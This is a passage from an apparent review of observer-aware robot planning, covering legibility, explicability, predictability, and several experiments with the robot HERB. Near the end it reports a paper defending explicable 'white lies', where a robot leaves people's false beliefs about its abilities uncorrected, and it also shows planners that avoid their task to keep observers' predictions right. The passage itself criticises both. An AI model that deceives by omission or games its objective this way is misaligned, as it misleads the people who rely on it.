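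Miura and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021) extended this to the *observer-aware Markov decision process*, in which the reward can depend on what an observer believes. One of its examples is a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk, where a pedestrian is unsure whether the car has detected them. If the planner earns reward for making the pedestrian believe they have been detected, the car starts braking at once.

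To calculate such a reward, the planner needs a list of the possibilities the observer is considering, such as the agent's possible goals, and an assumption about how the observer interprets the agent's actions. Miura and Zilberstein mostly assume that the observer expects the agent to be noisily rational and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In one maze with two goals, A and B, a step south has a probability of about 0.08 if the agent is heading for A and 0.05 if it is heading for B. An observer who initially thought the goals equally likely would be about 62% sure of A after seeing that step.

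Changing the reward and the list of possibilities produces different kinds of behaviour:

| Objective | What the observer is unsure about | What the planner penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The agent's goal | Distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal |
| Explicability | Whether the agent is acting at random | The probability the observer gives to random behaviour |
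| Predictability | The agent's next action or position | The probability that the observer's best guess is wrong |

Predictability did not fit the original framework well because the agent's next action changes at every step, while its goal stays the same throughout a plan. Miura and Zilberstein could include t-predictability only by listing every possible complete plan. Lepers and colleagues solved this in their maze research by letting what the observer is unsure about change from step to step. In 2025, they put all three objectives into one model, which also covers observers who can see the agent only some of the time.

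Predictability can also be easier to compute. An observer's beliefs about a goal depend on everything the agent has done so far, and Miura and Zilberstein proved that planning for such beliefs is PSPACE-complete, so exact solutions are probably impractical for large problems. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents approximate methods with guarantees. But if the observer can see where the agent is now, a guess about the next move depends only on that, so an ordinary planner can handle predictability.

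### How the reward changes the route

Lepers and colleagues compared legibility and explicability in a simulated open space with three possible goals, where the observer could see only one row of cells. The agent planning for explicability went straight to a visible cell that fitted all three goals. This move quickly showed that it was not moving at random, but did not reveal its goal. The agent planning for legibility went to the visible cell that best indicated its goal, then stepped out of sight and back again several times before going on.

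The explicable route had the lowest possible cost, while the legible routes had costs about 15% higher for one goal and about 60% higher for another. Miura and Zilberstein also found a maze in which the lowest-cost behaviour was the most explicable. Both results occurred because the simulated observers knew the agent's true costs. Explicability adds substantial cost when the observer is wrong about the agent, as the people in the room with the light bulbs were.

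A real person might find an agent that keeps going in and out of view more puzzling than clear. Dragan similarly found, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), that when a robot exaggerated its movements too much, people became more inclined to think it was heading for neither of the objects in front of it. Miura and Zilberstein's framework can allow for this by combining rewards. When they penalised the agent for seeming random as well as for being unclear about its goal, it made a smaller detour.

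Planning only for predictability can prevent a robot from finishing its task. Suppose a robot has to push open a stiff door, and each push has a one in ten chance of working. At each step, an observer will predict that the door stays shut, and will be wrong only when it opens. The robot therefore causes one wrong prediction if it keeps pushing until the door opens, and none if it stands still forever. Lepers and colleagues used a problem with this structure to prove that planning for predictable positions can fail in this way.

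They also proved that planning for predictable actions always gets the agent to its goal if the observer can see everything, because an observer would expect an agent going in circles to leave eventually and would be wrong each time it did not. The guarantee fails when the observer's view is limited. In one of the 2025 simulations, the agent stayed out of sight and chose "down" over and over. The observer thought it was somewhere else, where "down" was the sensible move, and so predicted every action correctly. Adding a small penalty for each move solved the problem.

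### What bystanders and teammates need

A bystander, such as the worker at the other end of the warehouse, may only need not to be surprised. Surprise can create extra work if it makes people want an explanation, as it did for the 33 people in the 2025 survey *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. But they were reading about robots, and people busy with their own work may be less curious.

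A teammate has to act on a prediction of what the robot will do, and a plan that seems reasonable may not be easy to predict. Dragan tested this with 18 people who prepared tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier motion studies. For each order, HERB reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Participants could start as soon as they had worked out which cup HERB was reaching for.

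Every participant worked with three kinds of motion. The predictable motion was an efficient reach, and the legible motion swung to one side to make the target cup obvious sooner. The functional motion came from a planner that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. For each cup, Dragan chose the least legible of several functional motions, which put the functional planner at a disadvantage.

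In the main comparison, the possible cups for the order stood close together. Participants needed 33% less time to identify the cup with the legible motion than with the predictable one (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. They did not finish the order significantly sooner (p = 0.27), partly because some of them looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve preferred the legible motion. The legible motion had no advantage when the cups were far apart.

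Chakraborti and colleagues cite this study, which Dragan and three colleagues also published as a 2015 conference paper, as a reason to be cautious about predictability in teamwork, but it used "predictable" in an older sense, close to what "explicable" means today. The study therefore shows that explicable motion may not be enough for a teammate who does not know the goal. It does not test whether foreseeing the rest of a plan helps, because participants needed to know only which cup HERB was reaching for. Fisac and colleagues' experiment with the toy robot is better evidence on that question, since people did better against a robot whose planner used t-predictability.

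Dragan's participants also rated how well each motion matched what they would have expected, given the cup. The legible motion tended to score higher than the efficient reach, which should have scored highest. Some participants called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient". Dragan suggests that they found this motion easier to work with and concluded that it was what they would have expected. In another of Dragan's studies, people saw an example of the efficient reach and then judged the motions without working with the robot. Of these people, 70% found the efficient motion more predictable.

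Ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91 in the tea study. The functional motion probably accounts for part of this, because it scored badly on both. Even so, if a designer had asked these teammates which motion they had expected, the designer would mostly have learned which one had helped them.

### Getting used to a robot

Chakraborti and colleagues conjecture that explicability matters less as people get to know an agent, which assumes that people get used to its quirks. Dragan tested how well people get used to a robot in a series of experiments on *familiarization*, which means showing people how the robot moves in different situations.

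Participants imagined how the robot HERB would reach for a bottle on a table and described the movement. They then watched three videos and chose the one that matched their expectation, or said none did. After watching HERB reach for bottles in 13 places, they took the same test again. They knew they were supposed to learn how it moved, but nobody told them which answers were right. In current terms, this test is closer to explicability than to predictability, because it measures whether the robot moved as participants expected.

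When HERB's movements were fairly natural, 25 participants picked its actual movement 62% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. They did not improve for bottles at the edge of the table, in places they had not seen during training.

Another 24 people watched a version of HERB that moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Their accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. In tests that included the more natural movement as an option, they chose it slightly more often (48%) than the kind they had just watched (43%). Dragan then gave new groups up to 29 examples, and they did no better.

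Familiarization therefore helped, but people still expected the odder movements much less than the natural ones. This counts against a strong version of the conjecture, because people most need to get used to robots that move oddly. The training was short, however, and months of sharing a kitchen with the robot might help more.

People learn simpler quirks faster. In the ball task by Thellman and Ziemke, one example more than doubled participants' accuracy. People also soon learned the habits of the fixed-preference agent in the maze study by Lepers and colleagues, but this hardly helped in the largest maze, which the researchers designed to make those habits less useful. People made 10.1 mistakes on average in that maze, close to the 10.3 that the model predicted for an observer who did not know the habits.

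The claim that predictability still matters for coordination is easier to defend, because even someone who fully understood the robot in the tiled room could not tell which of the shortest routes it would take. Dragan makes a similar point about legibility, noting that people are thoroughly used to human movement but still exaggerate their movements when they work together because some situations are ambiguous.

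Getting used to a robot can also make people overconfident. Dragan asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After familiarization, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and half of them were too close to be safe. The increase in the number standing too close fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Dragan suggests that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance.

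### Explaining an unexpected plan

A robot can also explain an odd plan instead of waiting for people to get used to it, as the rescue robot did by turning its camera toward the blocked doorway. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 5% chance that the doorway is blocked, and would expect the longer route only if it were. Before the robot moves, the commander gives that route a 5% probability. Once the camera shows the rubble, the probability is close to 100%, and the detour makes sense to the commander.

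Chakraborti and colleagues write that plans with explanatory actions are "never predictable", since nobody can foresee the explanation. This is true of the whole plan at the start, but the rest of the plan can be very easy to predict once the commander has seen the doorway. "Never" may also be too strong for a robot that explains every detour by turning its camera. After a few missions, the commander would know what a camera turn meant and would expect one before any detour, but could not predict when the next camera turn would come.

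If a robot can send messages, what it should say depends on which property it needs. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* points out that information about the robot's model can make its behaviour more explicable, while information about its plan makes it more predictable. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein added messages to their framework, so a planner can influence an observer through both actions and messages.

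### When matching expectations misleads

A robot is legible or predictable only if the observer correctly infers its goal or its next actions, but an explicable robot may reinforce the observer's mistake about how it works. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* notes that explicable planning is most useful in this situation, when the observer has not considered the robot's true model and the robot cannot explain it.

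This could cause harm in the example of the robot in the room with the light bulbs. Suppose the robot struggles across the room to the switch because breaking the bulbs would alarm people. They see nothing odd and still believe it moves easily, so someone may later rely on it to reach a fire door quickly, which it may be unable to do.

The paper defends such white lies by arguing that they have no malicious purpose and make the interaction easier. It also suggests a stricter rule, under which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one that best fits what people expect. The robot then never does extra work to keep up a false impression. The paper describes this as lying only by omission.

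This rule would exclude many of the plans that people found explicable in the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, because the explicable plan was suboptimal in seven of the 13 driving problems and all eight delivery problems. The rule would also make the robot smash the light bulbs, if that really was its only optimal plan.

The rule also does not correct the false belief. Suppose a robot cannot cross rugs and has two equally short routes over bare floor. If it takes the route its owner expects, the owner may still believe that it can cross rugs, and may later block its charging station with a rug.

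Predictable behaviour can also leave false beliefs uncorrected. The observer who expected "down" at every step had a false belief about where the agent was, but every prediction was correct, so they had no reason to doubt that belief.
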